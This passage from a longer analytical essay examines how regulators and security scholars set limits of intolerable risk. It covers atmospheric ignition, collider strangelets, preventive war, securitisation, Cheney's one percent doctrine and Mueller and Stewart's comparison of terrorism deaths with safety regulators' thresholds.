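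Such a policy needs a way to separate serious hazards from idle speculation. HSE expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Whether they must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be. By that standard, a regulator could ignore a catastrophe if nobody can explain how it would happen, and still take seriously an improbable one with a known mechanism. Somebody would have to judge which mechanisms are credible, as physicists have had to do at least twice.

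### Igniting the atmosphere

Early calculations for the atomic bomb suggested that an explosion might set off a reaction that burned the entire atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist who had hired him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

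Probably no one calculated such a figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) reviewed the Los Alamos analysis and found good physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

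Kent nevertheless thought that Compton had probably stated the limit, because Compton never corrected Buck in public. If he did, this is a rare example of a project leader naming the chance of global catastrophe at which he would stop. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing a single test programme against the needs of a world war, so his figure is a poor guide to what a company or laboratory may risk in peacetime. According to Kent, the figure caused no controversy when it was published.

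### Colliders and "killer strangelets"

In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and some members of the public worried that it might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, and both gave theoretical reasons for thinking such a disaster could not happen.

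Cosmic rays have been colliding with the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, Busza and colleagues derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years of operation. In their revised version, the bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars and arrived at a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

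Kent objected to the way the physicists described these numbers. Busza and colleagues first wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the Earth would probably not survive them all. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and said they were not trying to decide what upper limit was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version.

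Kent argues mainly from the expected number of deaths. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone comes to 120 deaths on average. If society is at all averse to large gambles with lives, the gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, and no government would have approved a collider certain to kill that many. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

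A better reply is that an upper bound is not an estimate. The true risk might be zero, and Kent agreed that on current theory it is. But he was testing how much reassurance a bound gives without the theory, and for that purpose it is fair to ask whether people would go ahead if the risk really were as high as the bound. His test does not apply to the argument in Busza and colleagues' revised paper that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. There is a separate problem of how far to trust a theory when the planet is at stake, and the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be greater than a very small calculated risk.

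Kent based his own limit on British radioactive waste policy, which he interpreted as forbidding a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. In proportion, the yearly limit for killing everyone should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion). Extending HSE's line with a slope of −1 uses the same calculation, but Kent's result is about a thousand times stricter because his starting point is stricter. The radiation authorities wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it reached 1 in a million, and they also applied that figure as a cap for certain unlikely natural events. Their upper bound for a waste site in general was 1 in 100,000. Kent's figure is therefore closer to a level of risk that society could stop worrying about than to the most it would tolerate.

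People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at around 1 in a billion a year. He acknowledged that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he disagreed. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He added that people may be able to deflect an asteroid, so even the natural risk need not simply be accepted.

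Critics told Kent that limits as strict as his would bring science to a halt. He answered that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC, and that society could revise a limit that proved unworkable. He conceded that basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 1 in 10¹⁵. A laboratory could therefore argue that an experiment's benefits justify its risk, but that is different from claiming that the risk is negligible, as the experiments' defenders had done.

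### Whether lost future generations count

All these calculations count only people alive at the time. Kent also tried counting the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, 10 million times the number living at once. Including them tightened his yearly limit from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10²².

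Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown person alive today above an unknown person in the future, and he pointed out that British guidance on radioactive waste already protects future people at least as much as those alive now. The guidance gives his view less support than it appears to, because it protects people who will live near the waste, and if humanity dies out, those people never exist. Kent conceded that it is hard to say who bears the loss. He suggested asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die on a planet that remained habitable. Anyone who says yes places a high value on future lives, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases.

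The disagreement has continued. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes longtermism, which gives great moral weight to unborn generations, and critics who reply that it draws attention away from catastrophes that existing people already suffer, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples. Others fear that governments could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. In 2001 the regulator HSE gave the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations as an example of a concern that had no generally agreed weighting.

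Applying HSE's line to the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive gives a limit of about one in a trillion a year. A regulator could therefore set a very strict limit without deciding how much weight to give future generations. That weight matters more in deciding how much a society should give up to reduce a small risk further.

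## When security studies treats a threat as intolerable

The risk calculations used for chemical plants and particle colliders do not work well for an intelligent adversary, who can learn about a defence and look for a way around it. Security scholars have other ways to decide when a danger justifies drastic action, most of which are not numerical.

### Capability, intent and the cost of waiting

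The traditional definition of a threat requires intent as well as capability. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers described a range of states, from those that will attack whenever they expect to win to those that no opportunity could tempt. He put the Soviet Union at or near the first extreme. He supposed that Canadian officials put the United States at the other, although it was far stronger than Canada.

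A government's best policy depends on its opponent's intentions. Only strength deters a committed attacker, but an arms build-up against a peaceful neighbour does harm because the neighbour may become frightened and arm itself too. No government can be certain of another's intentions, and Wolfers did not blame statesmen for erring on the side of suspicion.

Suspicion is most dangerous when the opponent is growing stronger. If war is coming anyway, each year of waiting makes it harder to win. The threat then becomes intolerable before it reaches its full size, while the government can still remove it more easily. This is the logic of preventive war, which means attacking an enemy who might attack later, whereas pre-emptive war means striking one who is about to attack. Gray, a strategist who wrote a US Army monograph on the subject, complained that people confuse these terms and suspected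 that some do so deliberately.

The difference affects who has to prove what. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) explains that a country claiming self-defence traditionally had to show that its enemy had attacked or was about to. The 2002 US National Security Strategy relaxed this requirement. The United States would act "preemptively" even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, on the grounds that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". The American and British governments then argued that Iraq had to prove it had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener compare this with the precautionary principle in environmental policy, whose stronger versions require the maker of a risky product to show that it is safe. They also note that the political left tends to favour precaution against pollution and oppose it in war, while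 the right does the reverse.

The main objection to preventive war is that the attacker exchanges a possible war for a certain one. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer real attacks, but it will also fight more needless wars. Willingness to wage preventive war can even create the danger it is meant to remove. Weapons bought for defence look much like weapons bought for attack, so each side's precautions alarm the other, a vicious circle that the political scientist John Herz called the "security dilemma". If both sides also believe in preventive war, each has a reason to strike first. Wolfers quoted Jeremy Bentham's remark that "each makes haste to begin for fear of being forestalled".

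Wolfers knew of no country that had started a preventive war on grounds of security, unless Hitler's attacks on his neighbours counted. Yet there must have been times when a war would have made a country safer. He took this as one sign that nations will not do everything that would make them safer.

### How much security is enough

Wolfers described security as the absence of threats to things a nation already values, such as its independence. He distinguished this from feeling secure, which is the absence of fear. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces, and it is hard to tell at the time whether it does. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations suspected it of hysteria. Wolfers thought the French had shown more foresight than the British, because the French had warned that the German danger would become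 acute only after about ten years.

Wolfers argued that a nation can have more or less security, so it has to choose a level. More security requires sacrifices, such as lower welfare benefits or longer military service, and at some point the gain no longer justifies them. Absolute security would require ruling the world, and even then the nation would face dangers from within. Statesmen therefore have to decide in each case where the line falls between "too-little" and "too-much" security.

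David Baldwin's *The concept of security* (1997) reworded Wolfers' definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". This covers dangers without an enemy. A building code, for example, makes earthquakes less likely to destroy a city, even though it doesn't make them rarer. Baldwin's version is close to the regulators' idea of a risk. Like a regulator, he wanted a government to state whose security it is protecting, which values, to what degree and against what threats, as well as the means, the cost and the period. The period matters because a fence, a fierce dog and a gun may protect a household from its neighbours this year, but befriending the neighbours may work better in the long run.

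Baldwin argued that the value of extra security depends on how much a country already has, just as a glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. He was responding to the claim, often made, that security must come first because nobody can enjoy anything else without it. He replied that the same is true of air, water and food. Prehistoric people may have lived in caves for safety, but they went out to find food.

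Suppose a port faces a 10% chance each year of a raid that would do £20 million of damage. One patrol boat would reduce the chance to 5%, a second to 3% and a third to 2%. The first boat prevents £1 million of damage a year on average, the second £400,000 and the third £200,000. If each boat costs £300,000 a year, the port should buy two and accept a 3% chance of a raid. If a raid would instead do £40 million of damage, the third boat is worth buying too.

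This resembles the ALARP calculation without the bias towards safety, and it has the weakness that HSE found in cost comparisons used alone. If boats cost £2 million each, the port should buy none and accept the full 10% risk. The calculation sets no probability of a raid above which the port must close. Baldwin accepted that people need some minimum of security to survive, but he denied that a rational policymaker has any interests worth pursuing regardless of cost. Taken strictly, his account leaves no risk intolerable in the regulators' sense, which is that no benefit can justify it. It also relies on probabilities, and Wolfers thought nobody could ever measure the chance of a future attack objectively.

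### Threats that an audience accepts as existential

In their 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, asked how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. A leader, or someone else with enough authority, presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people. If an audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or a war. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of later research, quotes their condition that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". On this account, a threat becomes intolerable when an audience agrees that it is, even if the danger is very unlikely.

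Baldwin objected to making urgency part of the meaning of security. Navies that want frigates and educators who want scholarships can both describe their causes as matters of national security, and if that label implies priority, nobody can compare the frigates with the scholarships fairly. His objection gives a finance ministry good reason to distrust the label, but it is weaker against the Copenhagen School, which was trying to explain how people use the label and what it lets them do.

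A more serious difficulty is deciding who the audience is and when it has accepted the argument. Buzan and his colleagues required only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. One scholar of drug and people trafficking in Central Asia proposed looking for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but got Parliament's formal agreement. *'Securitization' revisited* cites research by Paul Roe that distinguishes moral support from the public from formal support from Parliament. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether British society found the threat intolerable.

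An audience can also accept that a threat exists when it does not. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion it turned out that he had none. Securitisation theory explains how a limit gains political force, which a regulator's table of numbers cannot provide alone, but it gives no test of whether the limit is in the right place.

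*Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) describes how some scholars now apply the idea to humanity as a whole. Survival is then meant more literally, and the pressure to allow exceptional measures is greater. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) warns that people who study catastrophes on this scale also need to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent them.

### Governing the conditions for harm

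A burglar causes harm directly, and the police can arrest him. Dark streets and weak locks contribute indirectly by making burglary easier. A council deals with them through street lighting and building standards, and it has to keep doing so after any particular burglar has gone to prison.

Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. When politicians present an issue as a risk, which Corry calls "riskification", they are asking for long-term precautionary government. He argues that this differs in kind from asking for emergency powers. He developed the idea by examining claims that governments had securitised climate change. Governments cannot deter a rising sea, but they can decide where people build houses and how high to make the sea walls.

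Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, turned the distinction into signs that researchers can look for. They analysed 388 United Nations and European Union documents from 1972 to 2023 and interviewed officials. Signs of riskification included talk of vulnerabilities that need continuing management, reliance on technical experts, and tools such as models and assessment matrices. Signs of a threat-based approach included dramatic imagery, calls for immediate action and, in traditional cases, military resources. They found that the UN treated climate change mainly as a risk to manage and that this influenced how the EU planned to adapt to it. The EU later brought some threat language back into the UN. Corry's categories therefore describe ways of handling a danger, and officials can move the same danger from one category to the other.

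Other scholars argued that the language of risk lets governments make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. Corry answers that riskification is a separate kind of politics, with its own advantages and dangers, but this classification doesn't resolve the practical worry. Almost anything can be a condition for harm. A chemistry course, for example, makes poisoning easier. Under riskification, a government keeps managing such things but has no rule for when to stop or which of them to forbid. HSE's framework works in much the same way, through assessment, expertise and periodic review, but it adds an upper limit.

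In Corry's terms, an AI model that gives advice on making a poison is closer to a risk, and the person who uses the advice is the threat.

### The one percent doctrine

Shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar. In November, intelligence officials briefed US Vice President Dick Cheney on the meeting. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government should respond as if it were "a certainty", and added, "It's not about our analysis".

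It can be sensible to act on a 1% chance. *Who's Counting*, an ABC News column about mathematics, pointed out that even lower probabilities sometimes justify action. A 1% chance of a bomb that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, which a government should go to great lengths to prevent. The doctrine goes wrong by treating a 1% chance as a certainty. The effect is easiest to see when a government applies the doctrine to several dangers at once. The figures here are invented.

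| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths | Deaths if treated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Epidemic | 20% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flood | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If the government can afford to prevent only one of these dangers, under the doctrine it would prevent the nuclear attack and save 1,000 lives on average, although preventing the epidemic would save ten times as many. The doctrine multiplies the weight of the nuclear attack by 100 but that of the flood by only 2, so the least likely danger gains the most. A danger with a probability just below 1% gets no extra weight, although no intelligence service can reliably tell a 0.9% chance from a 1.1% chance.

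Suppose that bombing a suspected weapons laboratory would prevent the nuclear attack, but has a 1% chance of starting a war that would kill 200,000 people. On average, the bombing prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 2,000. An official who applies the doctrine only to the nuclear attack will order the bombing, while one who applies it only to the war will refuse. An official who applies it to both has to compare the consequences, which the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary. A limit of zero on extinction risk has the same problem.

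The doctrine also requires officials to respond to many false alarms. If they receive a hundred unrelated reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, they must respond fully to all of them, even though on average only one is true and there is a 37% chance that none is.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discussed the doctrine in the London Review of Books in 2008, in a review of Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Sunstein uses the term "substitute risks" for hazards that a precaution creates or increases. Waldron's example was Iraq, where acting on the chance of hidden weapons led to the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. The occupation also left the United States unable to use force under the doctrine anywhere else. Waldron compared American security officials to the mathematician John Nash, who during his illness saw coded threats everywhere and could not set priorities.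 The comparison is a little unfair because officials following the doctrine can still rank dangers by severity, although ranking by severity alone favours whoever can imagine the worst disaster.

Iraq is weaker evidence about the doctrine itself. Waldron noted that few of those who sincerely believed in the weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%, and that some officials had other reasons for wanting the war. According to Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the Bush administration plainly did not treat every 1% threat as certain. Since nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, the magazine saw the doctrine mainly as a justification for ignoring unwelcome analysis. If that is right, the 1% figure was not a threshold, because officials still chose which 1% dangers to act on.

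Security studies traditionally judges a threat by capability and intent. In November 2001, nobody doubted that al-Qaeda intended to kill Americans, but it was unclear whether it could get a nuclear weapon. The doctrine assumed that it could. This is the logic of preventive war without evidence that the enemy's capability is growing. Baldwin would have rejected the doctrine because it doesn't consider what must be sacrificed for security.

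The Copenhagen School's theory fits the later public campaign for the war better than it fits the briefing, where Cheney was speaking to a few officials in private. Under Corry's distinction, the problem is different: the scientists' meeting was a condition that might have made an attack possible, but the doctrine called for responding as if an attack were already under way. A government treating the meeting as a risk might have tightened the controls on nuclear material and kept track of the people who knew how to use it. The sociologist Frank Furedi calls the wider trend a shift from "probabilistic" to "possibilistic" risk management, in which people respond to what could happen and pay less attention to how likely it is.

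### What is tolerable "in peace or war"

Safety regulators also sometimes give more weight to consequences than to likelihood, which HSE wrote in 2001 might be necessary when the evidence is uncertain. Regulators respond to public alarm too. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay, England. Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities in 1996 because the public expected a very high standard of care for children, even though the historical risk of death from such activities was low and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants.

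However, officials published their proposals and consulted the public before the rules took effect. The numerical limits also came from negotiation, which HSE acknowledged reflected the values of the people involved. A limit like 1 in 10,000 therefore contains a political judgement, but people made it beforehand and can inspect it. The operator of a chemical plant can look up the limit, estimate the plant's risk and dispute the result. Nobody could check or dispute Cheney's 1% in this way, because officials applied it in secret to dangers they chose themselves.

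The weakness of fixing a limit in advance is that somebody must first foresee the type of hazard. HSE could set a figure for chemical explosions because they had happened before. When intelligence officers report an unfamiliar danger that may be only weeks away, a government cannot wait for a consultation. This is the best argument for leaving some limits to judgement, though it supports quick decisions better than open-ended ones.

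In paragraph 127 of its 2001 document, HSE wrote that "what is tolerable may differ in peace or war". It also expected standards to change over time and vary between societies, but it gave no wartime figures. The remark makes sense for risks in the tolerable region, because people accept more danger when they have more to gain, and surviving a war is a large gain. It is harder to reconcile with HSE's rule that benefits cannot justify a risk in the unacceptable region. If a war moves the upper limit, that limit already depended partly on benefits. HSE's exception for activities with "exceptional reasons" leads to the same conclusion.

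The remark also makes it important who decides that a country is at war. A leader who persuades the public that its survival is at stake can claim wartime limits without fighting another state, and may want the measures those limits allow. With AI, the same argument could lead a government to declare an emergency to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model, or to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse because it fears that a rival will deploy first.

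As a partial remedy, Stern and Wiener proposed that an expert office examine each planned counterterrorism measure, including the new risks it would create and how terrorists might adapt. White House officials review the costs and benefits of major health and environmental rules before they take effect, but in 2006 there seemed to be no comparable check on counterterrorism. The office would not need a numerical limit, but it would need enough access to secret intelligence to question the case for acting and enough independence to report that the case was weak.

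## Terrorism judged by the safety regulators' limits

In *Hardly Existential* (2010), political scientist John Mueller and civil engineer Mark Stewart went further than Stern and Wiener and applied safety regulators' numerical limits to terrorism. American officials were calling terrorism an "existential" threat, and Mueller and Stewart compared it with the everyday hazards that regulators already judge.

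### Counting the deaths

Mueller and Stewart took their figures from the Global Terrorism Database, which then covered 1970 to 2007. They left out acts of legitimate warfare and incidents that might not have been terrorism. They divided each country's deaths by 38 years and then by its population. The United States had 3,292 deaths, or about 87 a year among 308 million people, which is a yearly risk of about 1 in 3.5 million.

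| Place | Deaths, 1970–2007 | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,292 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Canada | 336 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Great Britain | 438 | 1 in 5.2 million |
| Australia, including its dead in the Bali bombings | 117 | 1 in 7.1 million |
| Northern Ireland | 1,758 | 1 in 43,000 |

They then collected limits from regulators in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. They also used a review of 132 American decisions on carcinogens, which found that federal agencies always acted when the yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 700,000. They concluded that regulators call a yearly risk unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps above 1 in 100,000, and acceptable below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 2 million. Risks in between might be tolerable.

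By this standard, terrorism in the United States was an "acceptable" risk, smaller than the risk from home appliances (1 in 1.5 million) or from road accidents involving deer (1 in 2 million). Using the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000, Mueller and Stewart calculated that deaths would have to increase 35-fold to approach the unacceptable band. That would mean at least one attack a year like 11 September 2001, or eighteen a year like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Under HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, deaths would have to increase about 350-fold.

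The bands are less settled than this suggests. Mueller and Stewart wrote that the Supreme Court's benzene decision found a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 unacceptable, but Justice Stevens had left the number to the agency. They also wrote that further precautions against an "acceptable" risk are scarcely worth pursuing unless they are remarkably cheap, whereas HSE still requires any reasonably practicable precaution against such a risk, as its action over domestic gas showed.

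### The test of Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is the hardest case for the method. Its average risk of 1 in 43,000 is less than a quarter of HSE's limit for the public, so the violence was tolerable by that limit. Yet Britain sent troops in August 1969, and the authorities interned suspects without trial from August 1971. The same risk was unacceptable by Mueller and Stewart's stricter limit, so the conclusion depends on which of their two figures one uses.

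The average also understates the risk in the worst years. The conflict killed 467 people in Northern Ireland in 1972, according to official figures given to the UK Parliament. A minister told Parliament that year that the population at the 1971 census was 1,527,593. The risk of death in 1972 was therefore about 1 in 3,300, three times HSE's limit, and it stayed above the limit every year until 1976. The dead included soldiers sent from Britain, so the risk to residents was somewhat lower.

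Averaging over a longer period makes the conflict look milder, though the events are the same. Mueller and Stewart updated their figures in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* in 2018, extending the Northern Irish record to 2015. The extra eight years added only one death, so the yearly risk fell from 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 52,000.

Mueller and Stewart's count of the dead is low. Official figures show 2,159 deaths within Northern Ireland from 1970 to 1981 alone, about 400 more than they counted for the whole period to 2007, though the official total covers all deaths from the "security situation", a wider category than terrorism. Malcolm Sutton's index of deaths from the conflict lists 3,532 between 1969 and 2001, some of them outside Northern Ireland. Averaged over 33 years and the 1971 population, that is a risk of death of about 1 in 14,000 a year, only just within HSE's limit.

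Averaging over the whole population also means treating everyone as equally exposed, but Mueller and Stewart note that most victims died in shootings aimed at individuals. HSE would have assessed the risk to someone in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a police officer or a resident of a district where gunmen were active. That person's risk could have been far above the limit even though the average was below it.

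None of this proves that the government's response was proportionate. The death rate was low when the troops arrived. In 1969, 13 people died, or about 1 in 117,000. The government was responding to riots and to fear of something worse, and a death rate measures neither. Deaths then rose 36-fold in three years. Perhaps the state saw the danger coming, or perhaps its own measures, internment above all, made the violence worse. Yearly totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A regulator who finds a chemical plant above the limit can order the owner to reduce the risk or close. Northern Ireland had no such owner, so the state had to act itself, with measures that could add to the danger.

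So the figure of 1 in 43,000 is poor evidence that Britain overreacted, because it leaves out how fast the violence was growing, who was exposed to it, and the possibility of civil war. Mueller and Stewart's definitions make it hard to add civil war back in. They note that people usually call terrorism war or insurgency once it becomes extensive enough, and they prefer not to count such violence. That is reasonable for measuring sporadic attacks in peaceful countries, but it would exclude the worst outcome of a terrorist campaign from the statistics on terrorism.

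### Attacks larger than any on record

A different weakness of the American average is that about 90% of the deaths occurred on one day. Without 2001, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 37 million, a tenth of the average. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* responds to critics who think such an uneven record can't be used to estimate future risk.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) put the chance of at least one attack that large anywhere in the world since 1968 at between 11% and 35%. There could therefore easily have been no such attack, and the estimated risk would then have been much lower even though the underlying danger was the same. A second attack of the same size in the United States would have raised the risk only to about 1 in 1.9 million, so Mueller and Stewart's conclusion would still hold.

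That conclusion may not hold for a much larger attack. The blog Slate Star Codex described a scenario in which terrorists steal a nuclear weapon and kill three million people. One such attack a century would kill an average of 30,000 people a year, or about 1 in 10,000 Americans, which is almost exactly HSE's limit. One every thousand years would put the annual risk at about 1 in 100,000, which is Mueller and Stewart's stricter limit. A 38-year record without such an attack is too short to rule out either frequency.

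Mueller and Stewart reply that predictions of nuclear terrorism have a bad record. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged an attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or other means, at 20% a year. If Garwin had been right, the chance of no such explosion in the next eleven years would have been only 9%. The fact that none occurred is good evidence against his estimate. It is little evidence against a chance of 1% a year, which is all the Slate Star Codex example requires, because at that rate the chance of no explosion would have been 90%.

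Their better argument is that terrorists would have to recruit corrupt foreign collaborators, obtain and move closely guarded material, set up a workshop staffed by top scientists and technicians, and then get a heavy, untested bomb into position, all without attracting attention. Stealing a finished weapon is also difficult, because states fit weapons with several safety devices and often store the parts separately. These obstacles are a reason to think the probability is very low, but they do not provide a numerical estimate.

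Mueller and Stewart also point out that tornado deaths can vary twenty-fold from year to year, and nobody thinks this makes tornadoes impossible to analyse. The comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because terrorism deaths were much more concentrated. Tornadoes killed 1,004 people in the United States between 2008 and 2017, across many storms, while terrorism killed 2,982 people there in 2001 and only one in the next six years.

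HSE's criterion for societal risk, which Mueller and Stewart did not use, allows a single industrial site an accident with 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years. Two attacks in the United States each killed at least 50 people between 1970 and 2007, an average of one every 19 years. Attacks on this scale were over 250 times as frequent as the limit allows, though it would be unfair to hold a whole country to a limit for one site.

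### Adversaries who adapt

Unlike failing valves, terrorists can research their options before choosing one. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this makes risk methods designed for engineered systems unjustified in general. Acting on an estimate can even make it wrong. Suppose officials decide that terrorists are least likely to attack a certain bridge, and so leave it unguarded. If the terrorists learn of this, the bridge becomes the obvious target. In that case, Brown and Cox point out, the officials would have done better to guess at random.

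Mueller and Stewart borrowed safety goals from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had itself chosen not to measure the risk of sabotage. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a court upheld the commission's view that existing techniques offered no meaningful basis for measuring that risk.

This objection weakens predictions about particular targets more than it weakens a national count of all deaths. If better airport security pushes terrorists towards shopping centres, the count still includes the victims. But the count can change as terrorists learn, and we can't predict that change from past deaths.

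Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorists in the West have learned very little. Apart from running people down with vehicles, they have mostly kept to bombs and guns, and many of the bombs have failed. One man who planned to attack a shopping centre in Rockford, Illinois, traded two used stereo speakers to an FBI informant for a fake handgun and four fake grenades. He meant to set the grenades off inside rubbish bins to "create shrapnel", although grenades already produce shrapnel. Cases like this are a reason to doubt that most plotters are clever strategists. They are weaker evidence about the rare competent group, and one such group caused most of the American deaths.

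In 2010 Mueller and Stewart also saw little evidence that terrorists were becoming more destructive, which made a 35-fold increase seem unlikely. Northern Ireland had an increase that large between 1969 and 1972, but it started from a low base and during a conflict between whole communities. By contrast, they describe al-Qaeda as "a fringe group of a fringe group". Their forecast for the United States therefore depends on a political judgement about how little support terrorists have there.

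### Low risk because of the spending

If guards and detectives are why few people die, the low death rate is a reason to keep them. Former Vice President Dick Cheney suggested in 2009 that security measures introduced after September 2001 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives.

Mueller and Stewart tested this idea against the plots that American authorities said they had foiled between 2001 and 2007. They estimated that these plots would have killed about 1,500 people, or 250 a year, if all had succeeded. Adding the 87 deaths a year that did occur gives a risk of about 1 in 900,000, which is just outside the acceptable band and still far from the unacceptable one. Police work therefore partly explains why the risk counts as acceptable, but the foiled plots come nowhere near supporting Cheney's figure.

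Foiled plots are an incomplete measure because they exclude people whom security measures stopped from starting a plot. Mueller and Stewart doubt that there were many, since anyone put off attacking an airport could easily find a less protected target. But they report that the chief planner of the September 2001 attacks thought the hardest part was getting his men into the United States. Border controls may have kept out others, whom nobody can count.

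Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, instead asked how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to be worth the money, which does not require knowing how many it did prevent. They calculated a measure's benefit by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. American governments were spending $75 billion a year more than before the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that this extra spending removed 45% of the risk, and that older measures and a more watchful public removed another 50%.

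| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed, without the extra spending, to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | About 1 a year |
| Nuclear explosion in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

The 45% is an assumption, but the result for ordinary attacks barely depends on it. Even if the new spending alone removed all the risk, it would have to prevent 750 small bombings a year to be justified. The nuclear case is less clear, for the reasons already given. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone worried about a nuclear attack should spend the money specifically on preventing one, which is sensible however likely such an attack is.

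### Harm that a death count leaves out

Deaths are often a small part of the harm from terrorism, by Mueller and Stewart's own estimates. They put the cost of the London bombings at about $5 billion, of which the 52 deaths account for $400 million, or 8%. A method that counts only deaths would miss the other 92%, most of which is lost trade and tourism.

Political harm is harder to quantify. Bloomberg View's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is* took up the columnist Janan Ganesh's attack on the "bathtub fallacy". Ganesh wrote that deaths in bathrooms could multiply by 50 "without a threat to civil order" but that terrorism could not. Fifty times the American average for terrorism would be about 4,300 deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart's stricter limit would rule that out too, but HSE's would allow it.

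Mueller and Stewart respond to the economic point by including these wider costs in their cost-benefit calculations, and the spending still fails the test. They also argue that the public recovers faster than people expect. In 2016 a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, but the city's hotel occupancy in early 2017 was slightly higher than a year earlier, before the attack.

Mueller and Stewart argue that governments choose how strongly to react to an attack. They cite a comparison by the journalist Gwynne Dyer. The 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada killed 280 Canadian citizens, about the same share of the population as the United States lost in 2001, yet Canada did not start a war. A large attack therefore need not lead to a large military response. But an official deciding how much to spend on prevention has to consider how the government is likely to react, including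 the chance that it will react badly.

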